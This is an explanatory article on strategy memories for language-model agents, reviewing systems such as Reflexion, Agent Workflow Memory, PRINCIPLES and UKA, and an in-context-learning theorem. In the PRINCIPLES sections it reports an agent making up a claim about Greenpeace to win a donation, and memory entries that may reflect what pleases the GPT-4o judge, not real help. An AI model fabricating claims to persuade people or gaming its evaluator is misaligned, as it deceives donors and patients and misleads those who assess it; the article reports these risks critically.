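# Strategy memories: how language-model agents learn behaviour without a change to their weights

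## How an agent can learn without a change to its weights

A strategy memory is a collection of written lessons about how to act, which a language-model agent stores outside the model and looks up in later conversations or tasks. For example, an agent that has failed three times to write a working program might store a note that it keeps forgetting to handle empty lists. On the fourth attempt, the note is included in its instructions, and the agent checks for empty lists. The model's weights have not changed, so a copy of the same model running without the note may well keep making the mistake.

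Most machine-learning systems improve when an optimisation procedure adjusts their weights. An agent can instead improve by using written lessons, which are cheaper than training and which people can read. A developer who rents a model over the internet and can't access its weights can still use such lessons to change what the model does next. But an agent that writes its own instructions may write bad ones, and accumulated experience can raise an agent's score but also make it less safe.

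### Weights, context and agents

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and continues it one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its weights are the numbers that determine how it continues the text. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed when people use the model, so every user of a given version runs the same ones. The context changes from one response to the next. It is all the text the model receives for a response, including the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents or notes that other software has added. The model retains nothing from a response once it is complete, so a later conversation can benefit from an earlier one only if a program carries text across.

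Carrying text across is useful because models adapt to what is in their context. Given a few worked examples of an unfamiliar task, a large model can often solve the next one. This ability, which every strategy memory relies on, is called in-context learning. Researchers first noticed it in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with a goal, a history and usually some tools, such as a browser or a code interpreter. At each turn, the program passes the goal and the history to the model, the model produces an action, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the history. A trajectory is the full record of one task or conversation, including the actions and their results. Trajectories can be very long, and most of their content is useless for any other task, so agents store lessons drawn from them.

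### The loop

Nearly all strategy memories use the same loop. The agent acts, and a judge, which may be a person, a set of tests or another call to a language model, scores the result. A language model then turns the trajectory and the score into a short reusable lesson (extraction), which the program stores as an entry in the memory. When a new situation comes up, the program chooses entries that seem relevant (retrieval) and places them in the context, and the agent acts again. In the empty-list example, from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the agent reviews the records of three failures and writes a single sentence that mentions none of them. Because the sentence leaves out the particulars, the agent can use it on a different problem.

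The design developed over about eighteen months. In March 2023, *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) had agents write a short reflection after each failed attempt and retry the same task with the reflection in context. Over twelve rounds, its agent completed 130 of 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, while the version without reflections stopped improving after six or seven rounds. Two months later, *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a growing library of small programs for playing Minecraft, which the agent wrote and tested itself. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) carried lessons between tasks instead of retrying the same one. Its agent practised on training tasks, distilled its successes and failures into a list of insights, and then had a single try at each new task. In September 2024, *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and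 colleagues, 2024) introduced an agent that extracted routines from its own web browsing. It completed 35.5% of the 812 tasks in the WebArena benchmark, against 23.5% for the best earlier autonomous system and 33% for one that used fourteen routines written by human experts. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) points out that this agent had no way of learning from a failure.

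Every step after the first depends on the judge. For ALFWorld, Shinn and colleagues used a crude rule that an attempt had gone wrong if the agent repeated an action and got the same response more than three times, or if it took more than thirty actions. In Agent Workflow Memory, a language model judged whether each finished trajectory had succeeded, and only those judged successful led to new entries. Either kind of judge will sometimes pass a bad attempt, and then the memory holds a bad lesson that looks like all the others. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Ren, 2026) gives reason to think that judging is the main bottleneck. It studied seven methods by which agents revise their own prompts, skills and memories, on six models, with more than ten million model calls. Some candidate revisions were helpful, but selection by score was no better than chance at telling them from harmful ones, so errors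 accumulated from round to round.

Zhao and colleagues had a model extract insights by comparing trajectories. It compared a failed and a successful trajectory on the same task to find the action that made the difference, and a batch of successes on different tasks to find habits they shared. The model could then add an insight to a list, edit one, or vote one up or down. A new insight started with a count of two. An edit or upvote raised the count, a downvote lowered it, and an insight was removed when its count reached zero. They included votes because even a successful trajectory may contain poor moves that mislead the extraction. Shinn and colleagues tested whether a written lesson adds anything to the old record, using HotPotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. An agent that also had a written reflection scored eight percentage points higher than one that had only its most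 recent trajectory in context.

Retrieval is trivial when the memory is small enough to fit into the context whole. Shinn and colleagues usually kept only one to three reflections. Zhao and colleagues put their entire list of insights into every prompt, and remarked that a longer list might need some selection. The usual tool for selecting is the embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text. A separate model computes embeddings so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, although real ones have hundreds or more. An entry about late deliveries has the embedding (1, 0), an entry about forgotten passwords has (0, 1), and a customer's message has (0.9, 0.1). Multiplying the message's numbers pairwise with each entry's and adding the products gives 0.9 for the delivery entry and 0.1 for the password entry, so the program fetches the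 delivery entry. In Voyager, Wang and colleagues stored each Minecraft program under the embedding of a description of what it does, and fetched the five closest to the plan for the current task. A high similarity means that two texts are about the same thing, but it is no evidence that the advice is good.

Placing the entry in the context is the easy step, but its effect is the least certain, because the model may follow the added text or ignore it. An agent uses its memory faithfully if its action depends on what the entry says, so that a different entry would have led to a different action. An agent can score well without using its memory faithfully, for instance because the task was easy or because any extra text would have helped.

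### The loop in symbols

The agent picks its actions according to

π_θ(a | s, R(M, s))

Here s is the situation, meaning the goal and the history so far, and a is an action. M is the memory, and R is the retrieval rule, which takes from M whatever seems to bear on s. The symbol θ stands for the weights. The policy π_θ gives the probability of each action, given the situation and the retrieved entries. After a task, the memory changes:

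M' = U(M, trajectory, feedback)

U is the update rule, which covers both extraction and storage, and the feedback is the judge's score or comment. The update does not change the weights θ. Shinn and colleagues had already put this idea in words when they described their agent's policy as a memory paired with a choice of model parameters. In the survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) split U into two steps. The formation step turns raw records into candidate entries, and the evolution step merges duplicates, settles conflicts and removes what has little use. They also note that the steps need not all run at every turn. Some agents consult their memory only once, at the start of a task.

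Agent Workflow Memory applied U in two modes. In the offline mode, the program applied U to a set of training examples and then stopped, so the agent started every test task with the same memory. A developer can read all of this frozen memory before anyone uses the agent. In the online mode, U ran after each test task, so the agent started the next task with a slightly different M, or a live memory. Two copies of an agent with live memories will diverge if they serve different customers, even though their weights are identical. A live memory also carries a risk of drift, a change in the agent's behaviour over time that nobody decided on.

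Because θ does not change, the memory can affect an action only through R(M, s). If the memory is emptied, the agent behaves as it did before its first task, apart from the randomness with which models choose words. Deleting a single entry can leave some of its effects in place, because other entries may have copied its steps. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that first learned a routine for finding a place on a map by its name, and later built on it a longer routine for finding the place's zip code. If someone deleted the short routine because it was faulty, the steps copied from it would remain in the long one.

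### Facts, instructions and fine-tuning

Agents keep more than strategies in memory. Hu and colleagues separate factual memory, such as a user's identity and preferences or the state of a document, from experiential memory, which an agent builds up by doing tasks and which includes its strategies. For example, "The customer lives in Leeds" is a fact, while "Ask for the order number before proposing a remedy" is a strategy. Agents often keep both in the same kind of database and retrieve them in the same way. Some entries are hard to classify, such as "this user likes short answers", which is a fact about a person but also tells the agent how to behave. Retrieval-augmented generation is a related technique in which a program looks up passages in a body of documents and adds them to the context. Traditionally, the documents come from outside and don't change, whereas an agent's memory grows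 out of its own activity, though Hu and colleagues concede that recent systems have made this distinction less clear.

A developer's fixed instructions also go into the context, and they may be worded exactly like a stored lesson. The difference is that a person writes the instructions and they stay the same until a person changes them, while the update rule produces the lesson and may later revise it. If a developer reads and approves a memory, then freezes it, little of this difference remains.

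Fine-tuning is further training on new examples, and it changes θ. Zhao and colleagues gave three reasons for avoiding it: it takes a lot of computation, it can damage a model's ability to handle other tasks, and it requires access to the weights, which the makers of the strongest models at the time did not give. A fine-tuned habit takes up no room in the context and doesn't depend on retrieval, but nobody can remove it by deleting a sentence, as they could with a written lesson. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) distinguishes agents by who runs the learning process, not by whether the weights change. In the traditional pipeline, engineers curate the data and schedule the updates, whereas a self-evolving agent goes on learning from its own interactions. By that standard, an agent that fine-tuned itself every night would be self-evolving, and one that relied on a list of lessons maintained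 by engineers would not. Some researchers do fine-tune an agent on its own experience.

### In what sense this is learning

Zhao and colleagues open their paper with a definition by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, under which a program learns from experience if its performance on some class of tasks, by some measure, improves with experience. The definition does not mention weights. The agent in Agent Workflow Memory learned by this standard, because its success rate on WebArena's map tasks rose steeply over roughly the first forty tasks and then levelled off.

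The model and its memory learn as one system, and most of what they learn is stored in the memory. The clearest evidence comes from Voyager. Wang and colleagues took the skill library their agent had built in one Minecraft world and gave it to AutoGPT, a different agent that works by breaking a goal into subgoals. They tested AutoGPT on four new tasks in a new world, with three attempts at each. It failed all twelve attempts without the library and succeeded in four with it. The library was the only change to AutoGPT. One can't normally transfer what a network has learned to another system this way. Notes can help only as far as the fixed model is able to use them, so a model that cannot follow a procedure gains little from having it written down.

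Mitchell's definition also requires the improvement to be real, and the evidence for that is weaker than the headline numbers suggest. Ren found that the typical margin between rival methods, a few percentage points, is smaller than the difference between two independent runs of the same method. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that when agents improve by changing the software and text around a model, the gains are unreliable and costly, and transfer inconsistently. The twelve-point gain on WebArena is well above the margins Ren describes, and the agent kept most of it on a subset where no two tasks came from the same template (33.2%, against 20.5% for a comparable agent without the memory). Claims that one memory design beats another by two points deserve much less trust.

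### Context as a temporary change of weights

In a mathematical sense, text in the context does briefly change a model's weights. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google Research, studies transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models. A transformer is a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which mixes information from the rest of the context into each token's representation, and then a feedforward network, which processes each token's representation separately. The feedforward network first multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W.

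Take one token x. Let A(x) be the output of the attention layer when the context is missing, and A(C, x) the output when the context C is there. The difference, δ = A(C, x) − A(x), is all that the context contributes at this point. Now look for a change ΔW to the matrix that would have the same effect as the context, so that

(W + ΔW) A(x) = W A(C, x)

This holds whenever ΔW A(x) = Wδ, and one solution is

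ΔW = (Wδ) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

Multiplying both sides by A(x) verifies the formula. The product A(x)ᵀA(x) equals ‖A(x)‖², the squared length of the vector, which cancels the denominator and leaves Wδ. The matrix is a column times a row, so it has rank one, which means that each of its columns is a multiple of a single vector and that it alters W in only one direction. Other matrices also give Wδ when multiplied by A(x), but Dherin and colleagues proved that this one has the smallest sum of squared entries and does not change W's output for any input perpendicular to A(x).

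A case with two numbers shows how little is going on. Let W be the identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged. Without the context, the attention layer passes (1, 0) to the feedforward network, and with the context it passes (1, 1). Then δ = (0, 1), the squared length of (1, 0) is 1, and the column (0, 1) times the row (1, 0) gives

ΔW = [[0, 0], [1, 0]]

The patched matrix W + ΔW is [[1, 0], [1, 1]], and it turns (1, 0) into (1, 1). The rest of the network then receives the same numbers as it would have with the context, so it produces the same output.

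The theorem holds only if A(x) is nonzero, and in its simple form it leaves out skip connections, the paths in a real transformer that carry a block's input around its layers. With skip connections, the equivalence still holds but requires an added vector as well as the change to W. An early version of the theorem covered only the last token and the first block. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended it to any token, any block and the normalisation steps that real models use. Dherin and colleagues compared the two computations in a ten-layer transformer, and the outputs agreed to within about a millionth. Both groups tested transformers that solved linear regression problems, and neither ran the comparison on a model trained on language.

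The model never runs the patched computation. The weights in memory stay the same, and ΔW disappears with the context. ΔW also differs for every token. Suppose a second token gives (2, 0) without the context and (2, 1) with it. The formula then yields [[0, 0], [½, 0]]. No single matrix works for both tokens, because the lower-left entry must be 1 for the first and ½ for the second. Dherin and colleagues conclude that, in general, no fixed change to the weights can exactly replace a context. They did fit an approximate one, which they call a thought patch, by averaging over up to a hundred sample inputs in a single-layer model. Installing such a patch permanently would change the weights.

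The equivalence also does not show that a model learns anything useful from its context. It holds for any text and any weights, even the random weights of an untrained network, so a false lesson also produces a ΔW. Dherin and colleagues show that the changes from successive tokens can be written as gradient descent, the standard procedure for training networks, but they acknowledge that this is true of any sequence of added changes. They have better evidence for a real resemblance to training. With a simplified kind of attention and hand-chosen weights, reading the examples in a prompt is exactly equivalent to one step of gradient descent on those examples. In a trained transformer, reading the examples and fine-tuning on them reduced the error in similar ways.

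The result is at most suggestive for agents. Innocenti and Achour note that their analysis covers one step of token generation, and an agent may produce thousands of tokens in a single task, with tool results arriving in between. The theorem also does not cover judging, extraction or retrieval. It does help explain why a sentence in the context can have an effect similar to a small amount of training. Anything that lasts from one task to the next still has to come from the memory and the program that puts the sentence back in the context each time.

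### Insights, workflows and patterns

Hu and colleagues describe strategy memory as knowledge of how to act, whereas a plain archive records what happened. They divide strategy memory into three forms. One is the insight, a standalone piece of advice such as a decision rule or a remark about a recurring mistake. Examples include "Always check for empty inputs" and the reflections in Reflexion.

A workflow is a sequence of steps. In Agent Workflow Memory, each workflow begins with a short description of its purpose, and each step contains a description of what the page shows, the reasoning behind the next action, and a command the browser can execute. Wang and colleagues told the model to divide tasks into smaller routines and remove specific details, so an order to buy dry cat food becomes a routine for searching for "{product-name}". A workflow leaves the model less to work out than an insight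 does, but it probably goes out of date sooner, since a website redesign can break a sequence of clicks and leave general advice intact.

A pattern is more abstract. It is a template for reasoning about a kind of problem, and the model fills in the details of each case. The survey's example is Buffer of Thoughts, a system that stores such templates and retrieves one for each new problem.

Hu and colleagues also describe two other kinds of experiential memory. Case-based memory stores past trajectories or solutions largely unchanged for the agent to imitate. Skill-based memory stores code that the agent can run, such as Voyager's library. The categories overlap. A workflow in Agent Workflow Memory counts as a strategy even though it contains executable commands. The survey lists ExpeL under cases in one place and under hybrids in another, because ExpeL's agent receives the list of insights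 together with whole trajectories from similar tasks.

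## PRINCIPLES: conversation rules learned from simulated dialogues

Conversations often give an agent less clear signs of success than browsing or programming tasks do, because a reply that comforts one person may annoy another. In *Principles*, Kim, Ong and colleagues (2025) built a strategy memory for proactive dialogue, in which the agent steers the conversation towards a goal of its own. In half of their tests the agent plays a therapist trying to relieve a patient's distress, and in the other half it tries to persuade someone to give to charity.

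Earlier agents for these tasks mostly picked a strategy for each reply from a fixed list of eight to sixteen, such as asking a question or offering reassurance. Such a short list leaves many situations uncovered, and language models tend to pick the same few strategies from it. Some researchers trained a separate planner to choose better, which requires labelled conversations and a lot of computing. PRINCIPLES replaces the list with a frozen memory of about a hundred written rules, which a language model derives from practice conversations.

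### Practice conversations

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, plays the agent, the user and the judge in the practice conversations, with different instructions for each role. Researchers call this self-play. Each conversation starts with the opening message of a dialogue from an existing dataset and runs for up to ten turns. Kim and colleagues ran fifty conversations per dataset.

At each turn, the agent names a strategy in a few words, then writes a reply that carries it out. The simulated user answers. The judge reads the conversation and picks one of four verdicts, each with a fixed score. For emotional support, the verdicts are that the patient feels worse (−1), the same (−0.5) or better (0.5), or that the problem is solved (1). For persuasion, they range from refusing to donate to deciding to donate, with the same scores. A model's verdict varies from one run to the next, so the program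 averages the scores from ten verdicts to get r_t, the reward for turn t.

A turn counts as a success if

r_t > r_(t−1)

so the reward has to rise. Suppose that all ten verdicts are "better" at turn 3 and again at turn 4. Both rewards are 0.5, and turn 4 counts as a failure, although every verdict was favourable. If a single one of the ten had been "solved", the reward would have been 0.55 and the turn a success. One vote in ten can therefore decide whether the memory gains a lesson.

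After a success, the model uses the conversation, the strategy and the user's answer to write an entry about why the strategy worked. After a failure, the program returns to just before the reply. The model gets the list of failed attempts and proposes a different strategy. The agent then replies again, the user answers again and the judge scores the new exchange. The program allows up to three revised attempts. If one raises the reward, the model writes an entry comparing it with the failures, and the conversation continues from the repaired turn. If none does, the program keeps the original reply, stores nothing and moves on.

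The entries share one format:

When [situation], you should [successful strategy], rather than [failed strategy], because [reason].

Only entries from repaired failures have the "rather than" part. One such entry is about a patient who is nervous about a talk with a friend. It recommends rehearsing the talk, by role-play or by writing down the main points, rather than simply encouraging honesty and empathy, because a concrete method builds confidence. Fifty conversations yielded about a hundred entries on average.

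Backtracking gives a cleaner comparison than ExpeL's pairs of failed and successful trajectories. In PRINCIPLES, everything before the reply is identical, so a difference in reward must come from the new strategy, its wording, or the randomness of the simulated user and the judge. However, the method only works in simulation, because a real person can't go back to the state they were in before a failed reply.

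### Retrieval and rewriting at every turn

When the agent talks to a test user, the program searches the memory again at each turn. It computes an embedding of the conversation so far and compares it with the embeddings of the "when" clauses. It ignores the rest of each entry, so the match depends on the situation and not on the advice. The measure is L2 distance, the ordinary straight-line distance between two points:

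d(x, y) = √((x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + …)

A smaller distance means a closer match. If all embeddings have length one, then d² = 2 − 2(x·y), where x·y is the sum of pairwise products, so ranking entries by smallest distance gives the same order as ranking them by largest x·y. The program takes the three nearest entries. The model then rewrites them to suit the current conversation, which Kim and colleagues call reinterpretation, and the agent plans its reply from the rewritten versions.

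This example and its distances are invented. The memory holds three entries, and to keep the example short, the program fetches only the nearest. A patient writes that she hasn't slept properly since her manager criticised her in front of the team. The agent asks which remark she keeps going back to, and she answers that she is more worried about facing him again on Friday.

| Invented entry | Distance at her first message | Distance after her answer |
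|---|---|---|
| When the patient describes a humiliation at work, you should ask which part hurts most, rather than suggesting ways to relax, because early advice can miss the real worry. | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| When the patient dreads a coming meeting, you should help them prepare an opening sentence, rather than telling them to stay calm, because a first step makes the meeting less frightening. | 0.60 | 0.38 |
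| When the patient feels that nobody understands them, you should ask about someone they used to confide in, because an old tie is easier to revive than a new one is to make. | 0.71 | 0.69 |

The entry about humiliation is nearest to her first message. The model rewrites it as advice to ask which of the manager's remarks stays with her, rather than suggest sleep exercises, and the agent asks. After her answer, the entry about dreaded meetings is nearest, and the model rewrites it as advice to help her work out what to say first on Friday. An agent that consulted its memory only at the start would have kept using the entry about humiliation.

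Rewriting a stored entry can adapt its lesson to a new subject. In a persuasion dialogue published by Kim and colleagues, one entry was about a donor who asks about cultural preservation projects, and it advised describing a current project and what a donation would do for it. The charity in the conversation was Greenpeace, so the model changed the projects to environmental ones and kept the advice. Two turns earlier, the rewriting had gone badly. The stored entry was about a person who doubts that a contribution will make a difference, and it recommended giving evidence of the charity's results. The person in the conversation had only said that a campsite was beautiful. The model rewrote the entry to be about someone unconvinced about visiting often, a doubt the person had not expressed, and its new advice was to stress the benefits of being in nature, with no mention of donating.

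In a published support dialogue, the program retrieved the same entry at three turns in a row. The entry recommends role-playing a difficult conversation, but none of the three rewritten versions mentions role-play. They recommend exploring the causes of the disagreement or talking about communication styles. This advice is sensible, but it came from the model rather than the memory.

### Results and costs

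Kim and colleagues tested the agent in 130 emotional support conversations and 120 persuasion conversations per dataset, again with GPT-4o as user and judge. A conversation succeeds if the average verdict at some turn exceeds 0.5. ESConv and ExTES are collections of emotional support dialogues, and ExTES covers more kinds of situation. In P4G the agent asks for donations to Save the Children. P4G+ is a harder version that the researchers made, with various charities and with users who have varied personalities and reasons not to give, such as money trouble.

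| Agent | ESConv | ExTES | P4G | P4G+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-4o | 0.5583 | 0.6667 | 0.9375 | 0.4917 |
| PPDPP (trained planner) | 0.5077 | 0.6846 | 0.9667 | not reported |
| Ask-an-Expert (model invents a strategy each turn) | 0.5846 | 0.6462 | 0.9083 | 0.5333 |
| PRINCIPLES | 0.7385 | 0.8615 | 0.9500 | 0.5917 |

The gain on ESConv is eighteen percentage points. With 130 conversations, a success rate of this size has a standard error of about four points, so the gain is unlikely to be luck. The plain agent may have had a slightly different set of conversations, because its success rate of 0.5583 matches 67 successes out of 120 but no whole number out of 130. On P4G nearly every agent succeeds, and PPDPP leads by two conversations, 116 against 114. The ten-point gain on P4G+ is less secure than the one on ESConv, since it comes from twelve conversations out of 120.

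PPDPP is a small language model trained to choose strategies. It learned first from human-labelled dialogues and then from 1,000 practice conversations by reinforcement learning, in which reward adjusts the weights. Training it cost about 11.5 times as much as building the memory, and on ESConv it ended up using one strategy almost every time. Kim and colleagues measured variety by entropy, which is zero for an agent that always uses the same strategy and three bits for one that uses eight strategies equally often. PPDPP scored 0.07 bits, while the agent with the memory scored 1.21, a little more than an even split between two strategies would score.

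One planner, DPDP, did better than PRINCIPLES on ESConv, with a success rate of 0.7923. It searches through possible continuations of the conversation before it replies. Training it cost $59.44, compared with $3.29 for the PRINCIPLES memory, and running it cost $16.29, compared with $5.30 for PRINCIPLES. It also needed more turns on average (7.52 compared with 6.36). For most purposes, seven extra successes in 130 cases are probably not worth the extra money and turns.

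### What the gains depend on

Kim and colleagues varied the memory in several ways and reran the ESConv test.

| Version of the memory | ESConv success rate |
|---|---|
| Standard | 0.7385 |
| Without the "rather than" clause | 0.6231 |
| Without the "because" clause | 0.6400 |
| Reworded as if, then, instead of, in order to | 0.7538 |
| Entries written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.7462 |
| Entries written by Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8615 |
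| Built live, during the test | 0.6615 |

The parts of the format apparently matter, though its exact wording doesn't. Without the record of what failed, the memory loses well over half of its advantage over the plain agent. The other benchmarks give weaker support for the format. With entries in free prose, success fell only from 0.8615 to 0.8385 on ExTES and from 0.5917 to 0.5667 on P4G+, a difference of three conversations on each. Leaving out the rewriting step lowered success by the same amounts. Having a model pick the entries, instead of using embedding distance, lowered success more on ExTES (to 0.7846) but hardly at all on P4G+ (to 0.5833).

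The Llama result is the strangest, because entries from Llama 3.1 8B, a far weaker model than GPT-4o, produced sixteen more successes than GPT-4o's own. Kim and colleagues note that the Llama entries were longer, averaging 83 tokens against 63, and suggest that more specific guidance helps. That could be right, but the evidence comes from only three models. The result is also a reason for caution about the smaller differences in the table, since Ren found that two runs of one method can differ by more than rival methods do.

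On ExTES and P4G+, 25 practice conversations already brought a substantial improvement, 50 gave the best results, and performance declined beyond 75, which the researchers attribute to surplus entries acting as noise. The best number of entries to retrieve was nine on ESConv and three on P4G. Extra entries also hurt performance in *METRO*, where Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt PRINCIPLES with the older GPT-3.5-turbo for charity persuasion and haggling over second-hand goods. With only the haggling entries in memory, the agent struck a deal in 48.5% of cases. When the memory also held the charity entries, the rate fell to 32.5%. The haggling entries were all still in memory, so the drop probably came from retrieval.

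In the live version, the agent starts with no entries and can't backtrack. It therefore learns only from turns that succeed at the first attempt, and its entries have no "rather than" clause. It still reached 0.6615, about ten points above the plain agent. A live memory like this needs a reward at every turn, and the source of that reward is not obvious outside a simulation, since people seldom say after each reply whether they feel better.

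### Simulated users and simulated judges

The choice of judge changes the scores more than the memory does. The plain agent's success rate on ESConv was 0.9154 when GPT-3.5-turbo was the judge and 0.5583 when GPT-4o was. That 36-point difference is twice the gain from the memory. Many earlier papers used GPT-3.5-turbo as the judge, so their success rates can't be compared with these.

Kim and colleagues explain that GPT-3.5-turbo often accepts a hopeful remark as proof that a problem is solved, while GPT-4o requires the problem itself to be dealt with. To check this, they had three crowdworkers rate each of seventy conversations where the two judges disagreed. The majority agreed with GPT-4o in 54 cases and with GPT-3.5-turbo in seven. This is good evidence that GPT-4o is the better judge of emotional support, but it doesn't show how often GPT-4o is right overall, because the sample left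 out cases where the judges agreed and both might have been wrong. GPT-4o also isn't always the stricter judge. On P4G, it gave the plain agent a score of 0.9375, while GPT-3.5-turbo gave it 0.8583.

Using GPT-4o in every role creates a further risk. The memory keeps whatever raised GPT-4o's rating of a conversation with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o then grades the test. Some entries may therefore reflect what works with GPT-4o rather than what helps distressed people.

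Simulated customers are also easier to deal with than real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulated users bring the same 165 customer-service problems to the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users. When GPT-4o played the customer, it was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, and hardly ever wrote a short message. Zhou and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to clinical or open-ended social conversations.

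Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern in *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition*, noting that some simulated users give in too readily while others refuse whatever the agent does. Their own simulator keeps an explicit record of the user's beliefs, desires and intentions, and they tested planning methods with GPT-5.5, a much stronger model than GPT-4o. In *Stop Training Against Soft Users*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list PRINCIPLES among the methods that keep the user fixed or model it weakly, and argue that high scores may reflect a compliant user. Their results only partly support this. When they made simulated donors more resistant, one planner's success on P4G fell from 0.677 to 0.616, but with more resistant patients on ESConv it rose slightly, from 0.969 to 0.980.

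In the first of two tests of PRINCIPLES that involved people, Kim and colleagues showed three undergraduates replies to fifty opening messages from ExTES. The students preferred the replies written with the memory to those of Ask-an-Expert and PPDPP on all four criteria, including comfort and helpful suggestions. But they saw only the first reply in each conversation, and they judged it as readers, not as people in distress.

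The second test, run by the rival team, is more telling. Yang and colleagues had five volunteers, drawn from their research group and academic colleagues, hold twelve conversations with each agent. In the charity task, the plain agent succeeded in 0.333 of cases and the agent with the memory in 0.600, compared with 0.620 and 0.770 with simulated users. Both agents did worse with people, as critics of simulation would predict, but the memory's advantage grew from 15 percentage points to 27. PPDPP did slightly better with people than the agent with the memory, at 0.633. The sample was small and friendly, but it is hard to attribute the whole gain to a lenient simulation when it also appears with people.

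### Collecting lessons on purpose

Later systems, including SoPivot, from *Agentic Social Strategy Discovery* (2026), use PRINCIPLES as a baseline. The closest successor in emotional support is UKA, from *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Xu, Chen and colleagues argue that an agent that learns from whatever happens in its practice conversations keeps collecting the same few lessons. Their agent chooses some practice replies for what it expects to learn from the user's reaction.

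The agent keeps up to three guesses about what the user needs, written in plain language. One guess might be that the user wants sympathy, another that the user wants a plan. After each message, the model estimates how likely that message would be from a user with each need, and the program turns the estimates into probabilities. The agent then drafts four replies and gives each two scores. Knowledge support, S_k, measures how similar the reply is to entries already in the memory. Uncertainty, S_u, measures how differently the user would react under the different guesses, which the model finds out by acting out the reactions. During practice the agent sends the reply with the highest

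S_u − S_k

and during the test, when the memory is frozen, the one with the highest

S_k + S_u

Suppose one draft has S_u = 0.3 and S_k = 0.5, and another has S_u = 0.1 and S_k = 0.8. During practice, the agent subtracts S_k from S_u and picks the first draft (−0.2 against −0.7). During the test, it adds the two scores and picks the second (0.9 against 0.8). The agent therefore experiments on simulated users, then relies on what it has already learned once the test begins. This requires 36 extra simulated reactions per turn.

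Xu and colleagues compared three agents on four open-weight models: one with a fixed prompt, one with a static memory in the style of PRINCIPLES, and UKA. On Sentient Eval, a Chinese-language benchmark that tracks the simulated user's emotional state on a scale to 100, the largest model averaged 63.4 with the fixed prompt, 74.2 with the static memory and 82.9 with UKA. On ESConv the differences were mostly small. The static memory raised the success rate by 0.6 to 2.4 points on three models and by 23.5 points on the fourth, and UKA added another 1.3 to 7.5 points.

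Xu and colleagues tested a reduced version of PRINCIPLES. To give every method the same amount of feedback, they removed the separate judge and the repeated attempts, and had the agent's own model guess whether the user's mood had improved. They also suspected that the original judge, which was closely tied to the simulated user, might leak information that an agent wouldn't normally have. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether UKA would beat the full method. It suggests that much of the eighteen-point gain on ESConv may depend on backtracking and a good judge, although the models also differed. In blind comparisons of whole dialogues, human raters preferred UKA to the static memory 57% of the time, a smaller difference than in the automatic scores.

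One side experiment tested whether the lessons depend on the simulator. When DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both practice and test, the static memory raised the score from 59.2 to 67.9. When Claude Opus 4.6 played the user in the test, the memory raised the score from 50.2 to 54.4, about half the gain. In another experiment, the simulated user adapted to the assistant during the conversation, and the static memory's advantage over the plain prompt shrank from 8.7 points to 1.4.

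The remaining experiment tested whether it matters which entries the agent gets. UKA scored 82.9 with its memory, 76.3 with entries drawn at random, and 70.5 without a memory. Nearly half of the benefit therefore did not depend on finding the right entry. Perhaps most of the entries are decent general advice for a counsellor, or perhaps almost any advice in the context makes the model respond more carefully.

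### Quick rewards and expert review

PRINCIPLES gains an entry when a strategy raises the reward immediately. A good therapist sometimes asks a question that makes the patient feel worse for a few minutes, but the rule r_t > r_(t−1) counts that question as a failure, and the program goes back to look for something more soothing. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their agent may favour short-term reward over the final result, especially in negotiations, and propose deriving entries from whole conversations.

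Yang and colleagues tried something close to this with METRO, a system that extracts both single moves and longer sequences of moves from transcripts of human conversations. In haggling it struck a deal in 0.575 of cases, against 0.485 for PRINCIPLES, and in the charity task the two were nearly level, at 0.780 and 0.770. However, METRO did even better at haggling without the long sequences, which the researchers attribute to repetitive transcripts. The long sequences therefore can't explain its lead in haggling, and the case for longer lessons is still plausible but unproven.

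The reward also doesn't depend on whether the agent's statements are true. In the published Greenpeace dialogue, the agent tells a potential donor that the charity is working to protect the area where they went camping. Neither speaker names the place, so the agent has no basis for the claim. The donor agrees to give, and the dialogue counts as a success. A memory built on such rewards can fill up with advice that works partly because the agent makes things up, and the wording of an entry may not show this.

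Kim and colleagues make no clinical claims for their entries, which no expert selected. They write that expert review and safety validation would be essential before any use in mental health. The review would be easy to organise, since a hundred entries of about 63 tokens each come to fewer than 5,000 words, which a clinician could read in an hour. The clinician should look for gaps as well as mistakes, because Xu and colleagues found no entries about safety or boundaries when they sorted their static memory by type.

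The harder problem is that the model rewrites the entries at each turn, so the agent acts on text the clinician hasn't read. The published dialogues show how far the rewritten entries can stray from the originals. A developer could log the rewritten entries and have someone check samples of them, or switch the rewriting off. Switching it off lowered performance by between two and three percentage points in the tests on ExTES and P4G+, which seems a reasonable trade for advice that a clinician has approved.

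## SoPivot: strategies found by comparing how a conversation could continue

One reply out of ten may decide a negotiation, but the final score doesn't show which one. Machine-learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem. PRINCIPLES avoids it by scoring every turn, but therefore rejects moves that only help later. Comparing a successful conversation with a failed one keeps the final score, but the two usually differ at many points. *Agentic Social Strategy Discovery*, published by Gong, Wang and colleagues in November 2026, describes SoPivot, a system that keeps everything before one reply fixed, changes that reply, and lets each version of the conversation run to its end.

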